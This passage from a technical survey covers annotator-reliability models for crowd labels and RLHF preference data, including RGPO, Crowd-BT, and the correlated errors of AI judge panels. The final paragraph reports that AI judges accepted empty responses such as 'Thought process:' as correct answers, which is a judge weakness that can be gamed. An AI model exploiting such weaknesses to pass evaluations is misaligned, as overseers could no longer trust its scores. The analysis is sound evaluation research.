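If annotators with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 answer 1 and one with 0.6 answers 0, the sum is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.1. The next annotator's score of 0.75 is too low to reverse the result, so the algorithm stops unless it is set to count a wide range of sums as near-ties. Without the random annotator, the algorithm could never detect that someone outside its top scorers had improved. In tests on four data sets with 11 to 13 annotators each, starting with only the top three lowered accuracy, and removing the scores lowered it much more. These tests measured accuracy against the crowd's majority, so they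 do not show that the algorithm finds the true labels. Its weights are also too even for that, because a score of 0.9 counts only 1.5 times as much as one of 0.6, whereas the log-odds weights differ by a factor of more than five.

### Gold questions

A *gold question* is an item with a known answer that a project uses to test its annotators. Some projects set a test before the work begins, while others mix gold questions into the normal work, where people can't make a special effort for them. As mentioned earlier, 100 of them measure an accuracy of 80% only to within about 8 percentage points. This 95% margin comes from the standard error of a proportion:

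1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078

Quadrupling the number of questions only halves the margin.

Much smaller tests are enough to catch people who answer at random. With 20 yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 14, a guesser passes about 6% of the time and someone with 80% accuracy passes 91% of the time. Yes and no must each be the correct answer to a good share of the questions, or someone who always gives the more common answer will pass too.

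Ranking competent annotators is much harder. If one annotator is 80% accurate and another is 85% accurate, the weaker one will score at least as high as the stronger on 100 gold questions about one time in five. A five-point difference would typically reach statistical significance only after each had answered roughly 440 questions. That much testing may cost a project more than it could gain from knowing which of the two is better.

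Gold questions add little to the models' accuracy when the crowd is competent. In Sheshadri and Lease's benchmark, Dawid–Skene's average accuracy was 82.2% with or without gold labels for a fifth of the items. On the tweets with 20 labels each, starting EM from every worker's score on 20 gold questions lowered Dawid–Skene's accuracy by 0.1 points. Gold questions help much more when the crowd is close to guessing. When Sheshadri and Lease's simulated workers averaged 55% accuracy, both majority vote and Dawid–Skene got only about 45% of the items right without gold labels, which is worse than chance. With gold labels for a fifth of the items, Dawid–Skene reached 75.3%. A method that estimated the confusion matrices from the gold items alone reached 82.2%, so in this case EM's use of the unlabelled items reduced accuracy.

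### Paying for reliability

Reliability estimates could be used to set annotators' pay, but payment changes how people answer, which the models assume is fixed. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) treats the design of such incentives as part of quality control, because members of online crowds differ in what motivates them.

The simplest payment scheme rewards annotators for agreeing with a colleague. Suppose the correct label is 0 for 95% of items, and honest annotators are right 90% of the time in both classes. Two honest annotators agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Someone who always answers 0 without looking agrees with an honest colleague on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and so earns more than an honest annotator paired with the same colleague.

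One remedy is to pay annotators for how often their answers match a colleague's on the same items, minus how often they match on unrelated items, to correct for chance agreement. The lazy annotator's rates are both 86%, so the payment is zero, while the honest annotator's are 82% and 76%, which leaves a positive payment. Dawid–Skene also removes the lazy annotator's advantage here, because it gives no weight to an annotator who always gives the same answer.

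Neither method removes the incentive to guess the consensus. Someone who knows that grebes are not ducks, but expects most others to call them ducks, earns more by repeating the mistake. Annotators could also all rely on an easy cue, such as the size of the bird in the photograph. Their answers would then vary from item to item and match closely, so both the corrected payment and the estimated reliability would be high. As people try harder to predict one another, their errors become less independent, and the models treat the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy.

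Paying by gold questions avoids the problem, because the reward depends on the known answer instead of on colleagues' answers. It works only while annotators cannot recognise the gold questions, which is harder to ensure when a project reuses them and annotators talk to each other. Luck also has a large effect on pay. An annotator with a true accuracy of 80% will score between 13 and 19 on most sets of 20 questions, so a bonus for 17 or more would often go to one annotator and not to another who is equally good. A bonus for staying clearly above chance is easier to justify than a pay scale based on small differences in estimated reliability.

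## People who compare AI answers: reliability in preference data

A preference comparison has two possible outcomes, so the two-class models apply directly, with a label of 1 if the annotator prefers the first chatbot answer and 0 if they prefer the second. The Dawid–Skene model can represent an annotator who tends to prefer whichever answer appears first, because that person has a high sensitivity and a low specificity. But a model that treats every pair as a separate item ignores the individual answers that make up the pairs. A pair is easy to judge when one answer is much better than the other.

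### Scores and choice consistency

The standard model of comparisons goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each answer has a score r, which in RLHF is its reward, and

P(first preferred) = logistic(r_1 − r_2)

A gap of 1 between the scores gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the gaps.

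The formula treats all annotators alike. To let them differ, we can give annotator j a *choice consistency* c_j that multiplies the gap:

P(j prefers first) = logistic(c_j × (r_1 − r_2))

With a gap of 1, an annotator with a consistency of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a consistency of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. An annotator with a consistency of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative consistency tends to pick the worse answer.

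This is GLAD's formula in another form. The size of the gap corresponds to the item's easiness, and its sign to the true label. GLAD estimates each item's easiness from the few labels on that item, whereas here easiness follows from the scores of the two answers, which other comparisons also help to estimate. As in GLAD, the scale is arbitrary, so one has to fix it, for instance by setting the average consistency to 1.

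A standard reward model assumes that c_j is 1 for everybody. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three well-known RLHF papers that made this assumption even though annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. If every pair had a right answer, and everyone were equally accurate and made independent errors, those rates would mean each person is right 75% to 87% of the time. The rates alone do not show whether everyone is equally imprecise, whether some people are careful and others guess, or whether people want different things.

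Assuming that all annotators are equally consistent distorts the scores. Suppose half the labels come from people with a consistency of 2 and half from people with a consistency of 0.2. The better answer then gets 71.5% of the labels on pairs with a true gap of 1, and 82.2% on pairs with a true gap of 3. A model that assumes a consistency of 1 for everyone converts these percentages to gaps of 0.92 and 1.53, so the second gap is only 1.7 times as large as the first instead of three times. Changing c doesn't fix this, because it rescales both gaps by the same factor.

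The distortion is worse if the two groups label different kinds of requests. If the less consistent group labels all the medical questions, a true gap of 1 between two medical answers is estimated as 0.2. RLHF weighs each gain in score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the finished system would improve less on medical questions than it should.

### Crowd-BT

An early method for estimating reliability from comparisons came from research on search engines, which need to rank documents. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT. It describes each annotator by an accuracy instead of a consistency. Annotator j reports the true preference with probability p_j and the opposite one otherwise, so

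P(j prefers first) = p_j × logistic(r_1 − r_2) + (1 − p_j) × logistic(r_2 − r_1)

The two models make different predictions for pairs in which one answer is clearly better. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with an accuracy of 0.8 still picks the worse answer about 20% of the time when the quality gap is very large. In the consistency model, the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows, and even an annotator with a consistency of 0.2 is right 98% of the time at a gap of 20. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who sometimes click without reading, and the consistency model suits those who read everything but have trouble with fine distinctions.

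Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 100 simulated objects and 100 simulated annotators with an average accuracy of 67%. They spent the same 4,000 labels in three ways and measured how many pairs of objects the estimated scores put in the right order:

| Use of 4,000 labels | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, 1 label each | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| 400 pairs, 10 labels each | 80.3% | 89.3% |
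| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 74.5% | 79.3% |

Labelling each pair once worked best. The annotators' estimated accuracies also had a correlation of 0.96 with their true accuracies, although no two people judged the same pair. Each object took part in about 80 comparisons, so its score could be estimated well from the other comparisons, and labels that contradicted the scores were probably wrong. The simulation was favourable in one respect, because its annotators were as accurate on close pairs as on distant ones.

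Crowd-BT's gain on real data was small. On a crowdsourcing platform, 624 people made 12,728 judgments of which of two texts was harder to read, and experts had already graded all 491 texts. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 68.6% for a version that gives each annotator a consistency parameter and 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave the worst result, 66.9%, because it discards how close each vote was. Chen and colleagues already knew these annotators were good, which left little room for improvement. Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect, but annotators had made only 20 comparisons each on average.

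Crowd-BT can also converge to the mirror solution. With simulated annotators who were right only a third of the time on average, it ordered 10.9% of the pairs correctly when it started by assuming every annotator was perfect, and 89.7% when it started from each annotator's results on five gold pairs.

### Choosing whom to ask

Consistency estimates can also help a developer decide who should label the next pair. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less consistent person is often more informative than the most consistent one available. Someone who occasionally picks the worse answer does so more often when the two answers are close in quality, so the frequency of these mistakes indicates how large the gap is. If someone always picks the better answer, their choices show only which answer is better, not by how much.

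For the consistency model, the information that one label gives about the size of the gap is

c_j² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that annotator j picks the better answer. At a gap of 1, a label from someone with a consistency of 2 is worth 42 labels from someone with a consistency of 0.2. At a gap of 3 the two are about equally informative, and at a gap of 4 one label from the less consistent person is worth about six from the other.

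In simulations with 21 annotators, Barnett and colleagues found that an algorithm that chose whichever annotator would be most informative learned the scores faster than one that always chose the most consistent annotator. It tended to use consistent annotators first, to find out which option was better, and less consistent ones later, to measure how much better. This is only a weak reason to hire careless annotators, because the algorithm was given everyone's consistency in advance and the simulated mistakes followed the formula exactly. If annotators also click at random, as in Crowd-BT, their mistakes on obvious pairs don't show how much better one option is.

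Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate each annotator's consistency, c_j, from repeated judgments of the same pair of answers. The log odds that an annotator picks the better answer equal c_j times the gap in quality between the two. Suppose one person picks the better answer 88% of the time and another 55%. Their log odds are 2.0 and 0.2, so the first is ten times as consistent, whatever the gap is. In a simulation with true consistencies of 1 and 0.01, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell these two annotators apart, but not people who are more alike. Real people also remember their earlier answers, so their repeated judgments of the same pair are not independent.

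Neither study trained a language model. Freedman and colleagues note that their planning method would need approximations to work with a neural reward model. They also warn that estimated consistency could correlate with education or cultural background, in which case the algorithm would query some groups less often and lose their perspectives.

### A reward model in place of Raykar's classifier

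In Chen and colleagues' experiments, every document appeared in many comparisons. A chatbot's answer often appears in only one, so its score has to come from a reward model that has learned from similar answers. Raykar's method for training a classifier together with the annotators' reliabilities provides a way to do this, with the reward model as the classifier. The reward model gives the first answer a starting probability of logistic(r_1 − r_2) of being the better one. If each annotator has a single accuracy p_j, the E-step becomes

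log odds that the first answer is better  =  (r_1 − r_2) + Σ_j (±1) × log(p_j / (1 − p_j))

with a plus sign for each annotator who preferred the first answer and a minus sign for the others. The M-step re-estimates the accuracies from the resulting probabilities and trains the reward model on them.

As in Raykar's original model, even items with a single label become useful. Suppose the reward model scores the first answer 2 points higher, but the only annotator, who is right 70% of the time, prefers the second. The log odds that the first answer is better are then 2 − 0.85 = 1.15, a probability of 76%.

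Crowd-BT gives the same probabilities as Raykar's method for pairs with one label, but the two differ when a pair has several. Raykar's method assumes that each pair has one true preference, which everybody tries to report, while Crowd-BT in effect draws a new preference for each label. If four people of similar accuracy split two against two, Raykar's method implies that two of them made a mistake. Under Crowd-BT, the split can also arise because the two answers have similar scores.

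If a neural reward model memorised its training labels, its predictions would match every annotator's labels, and everyone would seem reliable. Using held-out predictions prevents this, but does not correct for biases that most annotators share. If most annotators prefer longer answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher, and the method will lower its reliability estimate for anyone who judges by content alone.

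A developer can instead put the consistencies into the training loss. The standard loss for each comparison is −log logistic(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l that of the other. Multiplying the difference r_w − r_l by annotator j's consistency, c_j, reduces the influence of inconsistent annotators on the scores. The consistencies must be learned too. Liu and colleagues object that one number per person is too restrictive, because someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompts and not on others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) therefore lets consistency depend on the context. Its algorithm alternates between improving the reward model and the model of consistency, and it also calculates how uncertain each score is. A system that generates several answers and shows the user only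 one can then choose the answer with the highest lower bound on its score, which avoids answers that score well only by chance.

### RGPO: Dawid–Skene for chatbot training

The most direct test of Dawid–Skene on preference data comes from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, RGPO ("Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization"), has no separate reward model. It builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula but takes as an answer's reward

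reward = constant × log(probability of the answer now / its probability before training)

Raising the reward of the preferred answer thus means making the model more likely to write it. Ordinary DPO treats a preference that won by three votes to two exactly like one that won by five to nothing. RGPO changes both the labels and the weight of each pair:

1. Turn each annotator's judgment into one of three labels: first answer better, tie, or second answer better.
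2. Fit the Dawid–Skene model with EM, using a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator. The true label can also be a tie.
3. Give each annotator a *reliability score*, the average of the three diagonal entries of their matrix. Random guessing gives one third.
4. Take the most probable true label for each pair, and drop the pair if that label is a tie.
5. Measure how far the annotators agree. Ignore those who voted for a tie, and let S be the share of the remaining reliability that belongs to people who prefer the first answer. The disagreement is the *entropy* H = −S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S), which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split.
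6. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½ × [1 + tanh(1 − H)] and train the model.

Tanh rises smoothly from tanh(0) = 0 to tanh(1) = 0.76, so the weight is 0.50 for an even split and 0.88 for a unanimous vote. If annotators with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 prefer the first answer and one with 0.5 prefers the second, S is 0.81 and the weight is 0.64. By this formula, even the most disputed pair left after step 4 counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

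The reliability scores also have less influence in step 5 than in step 2. Dawid–Skene gives a random guesser no weight and reverses the answers of someone who is usually wrong. In step 5 the guesser keeps a positive weight, and someone who is usually wrong still counts in favour of the answer they chose. Huang and colleagues are only partly right that the scores do not unfairly penalise people who received many ambiguous pairs. The tie class can account for pairs whose answers are equally good, but the model has no difficulty parameter, so a mistake on a close pair lowers a person's score as much as a mistake on an obvious one.

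### Results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang and colleagues used two public data sets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers with four labels per pair, and its 227 annotators include ordinary workers and experts in particular fields. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs rated on a six-point scale. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and applied RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO omits the comparison to the model before training, and IPO aims for a fixed gap between the answers instead of an ever larger one.

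Arena-Hard is a test of 500 difficult requests, on which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of wins without and with RGPO:

| Data and method | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7 → 46.6 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1 → 37.6 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9 → 53.1 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
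| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0 → 36.7 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1 → 26.1 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0 → 41.8 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Ten of the twelve results improved, four of them significantly. On a second test, AlpacaEval 2, with scores corrected for the AI judge's preference for long answers, all twelve improved, though one by only 0.06 points.

RGPO's largest gains over ordinary training on Arena-Hard came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had badly lowered both models' results. RGPO recovered part of this loss, but both models still won less often than before any training. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3's length-corrected win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 40.3% with RGPO, while Qwen2.5's fell from 49.1% to 38.5%, so Qwen2.5 did better on both benchmarks without this training.

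Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. For Llama-3 with DPO on MultiPref, Huang and colleagues tried six settings of a constant that controls how steeply the weights rise with agreement. The Arena-Hard results varied between 44.3 and 46.6 with no clear pattern, and they reported the highest in their main table. The six results average 45.3, which would be a gain of 1.6 points over DPO instead of 2.9.

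They also removed each half of the method in turn, again for Llama-3 with DPO on MultiPref:

| Version | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7 | 35.6 |
| Agreement weights only | 42.5 | 35.8 |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 45.4 | 37.5 |
| Full RGPO | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| DPO without low-confidence labels | 45.2 | 36.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the Dawid–Skene step. The agreement weights help only when combined with it, and they lower the Arena-Hard result when used alone.

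The last row is a control, a version of DPO trained without the labels that MultiPref's annotators had marked as unsure or as random guesses. It achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of its gain on AlpacaEval 2, without estimating anyone's reliability. Huang and colleagues conclude that RGPO does more than remove doubtful data.

The control is too weak to support this conclusion, because it removed only 1,712 of the 41,844 labels, about 4%. RGPO removes much more. Dawid–Skene classifies 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for simple voting, and on HelpSteer2 the shares are 32% and 12%. Both versions drop their ties, so RGPO trains on about 7,400 MultiPref pairs and ordinary DPO on about 9,200. The smaller training set also explains why each pass through the data took 19% less time with RGPO, which Huang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency.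 A better control would drop the same number of pairs by a simple rule, such as removing those with the closest votes. Without it, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from estimating annotators' reliability and how much from leaving out disputed pairs.

Dawid–Skene sometimes picks an answer when annotators are evenly split. On one MultiPref request, for ways to keep food warm, two annotators preferred the first answer and two preferred the second. RGPO chose the first, where a vote count would have given a tie. Nobody has checked how often such decisions are right, because the data have no gold labels.

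The reliability scores are also hard to interpret. On MultiPref they average 0.65, and most lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that scores below 0.4 came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs, so these scores are evidence of too little data rather than poor work. A prior like the one Pullin and colleagues use would have pulled them towards the average.

HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so RGPO treated each of the six positions in the data as one person. The positions received scores from 0.48 to 0.70, and some had consistently higher ratings or larger differences between the two answers. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But different people may have filled the same position on different pairs. Also, if the order of the ratings depends on the ratings themselves, positions would differ even if everyone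 were equally reliable. The improvements on HelpSteer2 are therefore not evidence that estimating individual reliability helps.

Only AI judges compared the finished models' answers in these evaluations. The results show that RGPO often produces answers that an AI judge prefers. It is untested whether the people whose preferences the method tries to recover would agree.

### What data the models need

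Dawid–Skene needs several labels on at least some of the pairs. With one label per item, the factor L − 1 in Karger and colleagues' threshold is zero, so the threshold cannot be met however many labels each person gives. With MultiPref's four labels per pair and average of 184 per person, the threshold is easy to pass. Even a crowd whose members are right about 60% of the time would be good enough if the work were spread evenly. A reward model removes the need for repeated labels only to the extent that its scores are accurate.

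The data must also show which labels come from the same person. A random number for each person is enough if it stays the same throughout the data set. Developers who employ annotators can easily record this, but Huang and colleagues report that many public preference data sets omit it. They also found very few data sets with several labels per pair and used only two of them, one of which lacked annotator identities. Most public data therefore cannot support this kind of analysis.

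Finally, each person needs to label enough pairs. If someone with a consistency of 1 judges 100 pairs whose gaps are known to be 1, the 95% margin for their estimated consistency is about ±0.44. That is precise enough to distinguish this person from a guesser, but not from a colleague with a consistency of 1.3. With 20 comparisons per person, as in Chen and colleagues' data, the margin is almost 1, and uncertainty about the gaps widens it further.

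Gold questions are less useful for preference comparisons than for images. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference comparison typically has no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. A developer can still test people on pairs in which one answer is clearly bad. But at a gap of 6, someone with a consistency of 0.5 passes 95% of these questions, and someone with a consistency of 2 passes almost all of them. At a gap of 1, they would score 62% and 88%. Pairs with a small gap therefore distinguish the two people better, but the developer has less basis for claiming to know which answer is right.

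Judging annotators by the finished system's performance does not work well either. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes that performance as a delayed and noisy measure of one person's effort that also reflects everyone else's. The average MultiPref annotator supplied 0.4% of the labels, and the effect of that share would be too small to detect among differences like the two points on Arena-Hard between settings of RGPO.

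### Ordinary users as annotators

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. These comparisons are cheap and plentiful, and users often know more about their own questions than a hired annotator would. But many users may click without reading. Because users choose the questions, a developer cannot run the usual checks, which are to slip in gold questions or have several people judge the same pair.

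Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better than the other. People who read the answers will choose the better model more often than people who click at random. If μ is the share of comparisons that the better model wins among attentive users, then

P(user j chooses the better model) = ½ + η_j × (μ − ½)

where η_j is the user's *attentiveness*, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the better model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 in about 27. Chance alone typically moves these numbers by 3 or 4, so 50 comparisons give a useful but imperfect indication.

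Users' choices alone cannot determine both μ and attentiveness. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. If the true μ is 0.74, an estimate from 50 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, which makes the attentiveness estimates quite uncertain. However, an error in μ shifts all users' estimates in the same direction, so it hardly changes their ranking. EM then estimates the distribution of attentiveness across users, which serves as a prior for each individual.

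They tested the method with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the choices of attentive users, and inattentive ones chose at random. They then trained Qwen2.5 with DPO, either on all the comparisons or on those of the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. The last column shows what the method could achieve if it knew everyone's true attentiveness. The percentages are wins against the model before training:

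| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Estimated top 80% | True attentiveness known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Moderately unequal | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Identical | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are identical, attentive users choose each half the time, just like random ones, and filtering has no benefit. A larger difference between the models makes attentive users easier to recognise, but Cai and Li cite evidence that very weak answers are poor training examples. How many users to remove also depends on the crowd, since removing many discards good data if most are attentive.

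Real users would be harder to judge. The experiments use the same μ for everyone, but the better model may be much better at programming and no better at poetry. Someone who asks only for poems would then look inattentive, however carefully they read. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which requires an estimate of μ for each kind of prompt. Attention may also vary, since people probably read short answers more carefully than long ones. A user who sees two answers only occasionally may take months to make 50 comparisons.

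The method also cannot distinguish inattention from an unusual preference. Someone who consistently prefers the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they are shorter, gets an attentiveness estimate near zero. Filtering would remove this person's comparisons along with the random ones.

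## When annotators make the same mistakes: AI judges and answers people cannot check

Reliability models can label a shared mistake as the correct answer, as in the copying example. AI judges often share mistakes, perhaps because their developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. People share mistakes too, especially when a wrong answer looks right and is hard to check.

### Nine judges and about two votes

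In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured how often nine AI judges from seven model families are wrong about the same items. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three data sets. Every item had also been labelled by 100 people, whose most common answer served as the gold label. In two of the data sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation.

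Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. It is 0 if the two judges' errors are independent, and 1 if both are always wrong on the same items. The average on MNLI was 0.391. The judges were wrong on about 32.5% of the items, so two judges with independent errors would both be wrong on about 11%. With a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on about 19%.

The share of wrong votes varies less by chance as a panel grows, but correlated errors weaken this effect. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges whose votes would vary as little as the panel's. For k judges it is

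effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges on MNLI, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently. The table compares this prediction with the actual results. The task in RewardBench, the fourth data set, is to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

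| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of these unanimous answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, only about 0.02% would be wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the majority's accuracy, to 69.2%.

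Shared difficulty could explain some of this. The simulation allows for it by using separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. On MNLI, this adjustment accounts for only 7% of the gap between the predicted and actual accuracy. But AI models may not find the same items hard as people do, so difficulty could explain more of the gap. Some of the errors are also debatable. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the people had given the panel's answer.

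Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but the evidence for this is weak. One of the schemes weighted each judge by its accuracy, measured with gold labels. On MNLI the accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the weights were nearly equal and could only break ties. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Finding that judge requires gold labels, but the votes contain more information than a majority vote uses.

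Kohli estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language data sets, about twice as many as the AI judges. This comparison favours people. Kohli draws ten labels per item from the pooled answers of the 100 annotators, as if people were interchangeable, so the estimate cannot reflect habits that particular people share. The gold label is also the people's own most common answer, so only the AI judges can all be wrong about an item.

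### Larger and newer panels

Adding more judges does not solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same three data sets and found that together they supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. At estimating what share of the population would give each answer, the panel did about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would do no better than about four people.

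Choosing judges that make different mistakes helps a little. Li and colleagues took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong judges they replaced had mostly repeated one another. Finding these replacements required gold labels.

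Stronger models released since Kohli's study also share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these errors. Part of the overlap may come from a difference in standards. These judges gave lower ratings than people did on most rating scales, perhaps because the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

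Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like a Gemma model's than a smaller Qwen model's. Combining two models helped most when one was quick to reach a verdict and the other was reluctant. Models from the same company can also differ. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked OpenAI models to find the step at which an AI agent's work had gone wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3. It is therefore better to measure how much models' errors overlap on a sample with gold labels than to infer it from their names.

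*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, to check labels for online shopping data. The panel outperformed every individual judge in it, even though it provided only 2.6 effective votes. The errors of judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding another prompt for the same family contributed little.

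### What better models can fix without gold labels

Judges often give ratings, which contain more information than yes-or-no votes. Junhyung Ahn's *AGORA* assumes that each item has a hidden quality, and that the probability of judge j giving item i a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = logistic(a_j × quality_i − τ_jk)

The reliability a_j measures how strongly the judge's ratings depend on quality, and the thresholds τ_jk describe how generous the judge is. EM estimates both, along with the qualities. A judge that rates at random gets a reliability near zero and has almost no influence. *AGORA* also uses the fact that different aspects of quality tend to be correlated, so a rating for coherence helps estimate relevance.

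On a five-point scale, this takes five parameters per judge, compared with 20 for Dawid–Skene. Ahn proves that on scales with three to ten levels, Dawid–Skene almost always needs more items to reach the same accuracy, even when both models are correct. The smaller model loses this advantage on scales with two levels.

Ahn tested this on 100 random panels of five judges, using human ratings of news summaries, dialogue responses and translations. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the human ratings, first with 50 items and then with all of them:

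| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 → 0.543 | 0.715 → 0.703 | 0.441 → 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 → 0.561 | 0.702 → 0.717 | 0.420 → 0.438 |
| *AGORA* | 0.545 → 0.568 | 0.728 → 0.729 | 0.450 → 0.439 |

*AGORA* did best in every case, but its lead over Dawid–Skene was small with hundreds or thousands of items. It also assumes independent errors, and Ahn acknowledges that it inherits any bias all the judges share.

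Such a bias can even make the best judge look like the worst. Suppose nine judges' ratings are each the sum of an answer's quality, its length and random noise, and these three components are independent and have equal variance. A tenth judge has the same amount of noise but ignores length. The tenth judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.71 with quality, compared with 0.58 for each of the others. But the other nine share a component equal to quality plus length. The tenth judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.50 with that sum, compared with 0.82 for each of the others. A method that infers reliability from agreement will therefore rank the tenth judge last.

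*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats biases like this as additional hidden factors. It analyses how the judges' scores vary together and separates links between particular judges from patterns shared by the whole panel. It then splits the shared patterns into factors and weights each judge by how strongly their scores respond to quality. The calculation does not show which factor is quality, so by default *CARE* chooses the strongest, which will be length if length affects the scores more than quality does. When that is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items rated by people to identify the right factor.

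They tested two versions, CARE-Tensor and CARE-SVD, with panels of 11 to 20 small models on six sets of yes-or-no labels and preferences. CARE-Tensor was right 72% of the time on average, compared with 64% for majority vote, 66% for GLAD and 62% for Dawid–Skene, and it beat all three on every data set. On two of the data sets, Dawid–Skene scored 55% while majority vote scored 70%. CARE-SVD was the best method on two data sets but scored 54% on another, below the 63% for majority vote. A user without gold labels could not have known which version to choose.

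*CARE* can also catch some obvious mistakes that judges share. Zhao and colleagues gave the judges the correct answer to each question and a response that contained only the words "Thought process:". The majority accepted 67% of these responses as correct, while CARE-Tensor accepted none. When the response was just the word "Solution", the majority accepted 56% and CARE-Tensor still accepted 37%.

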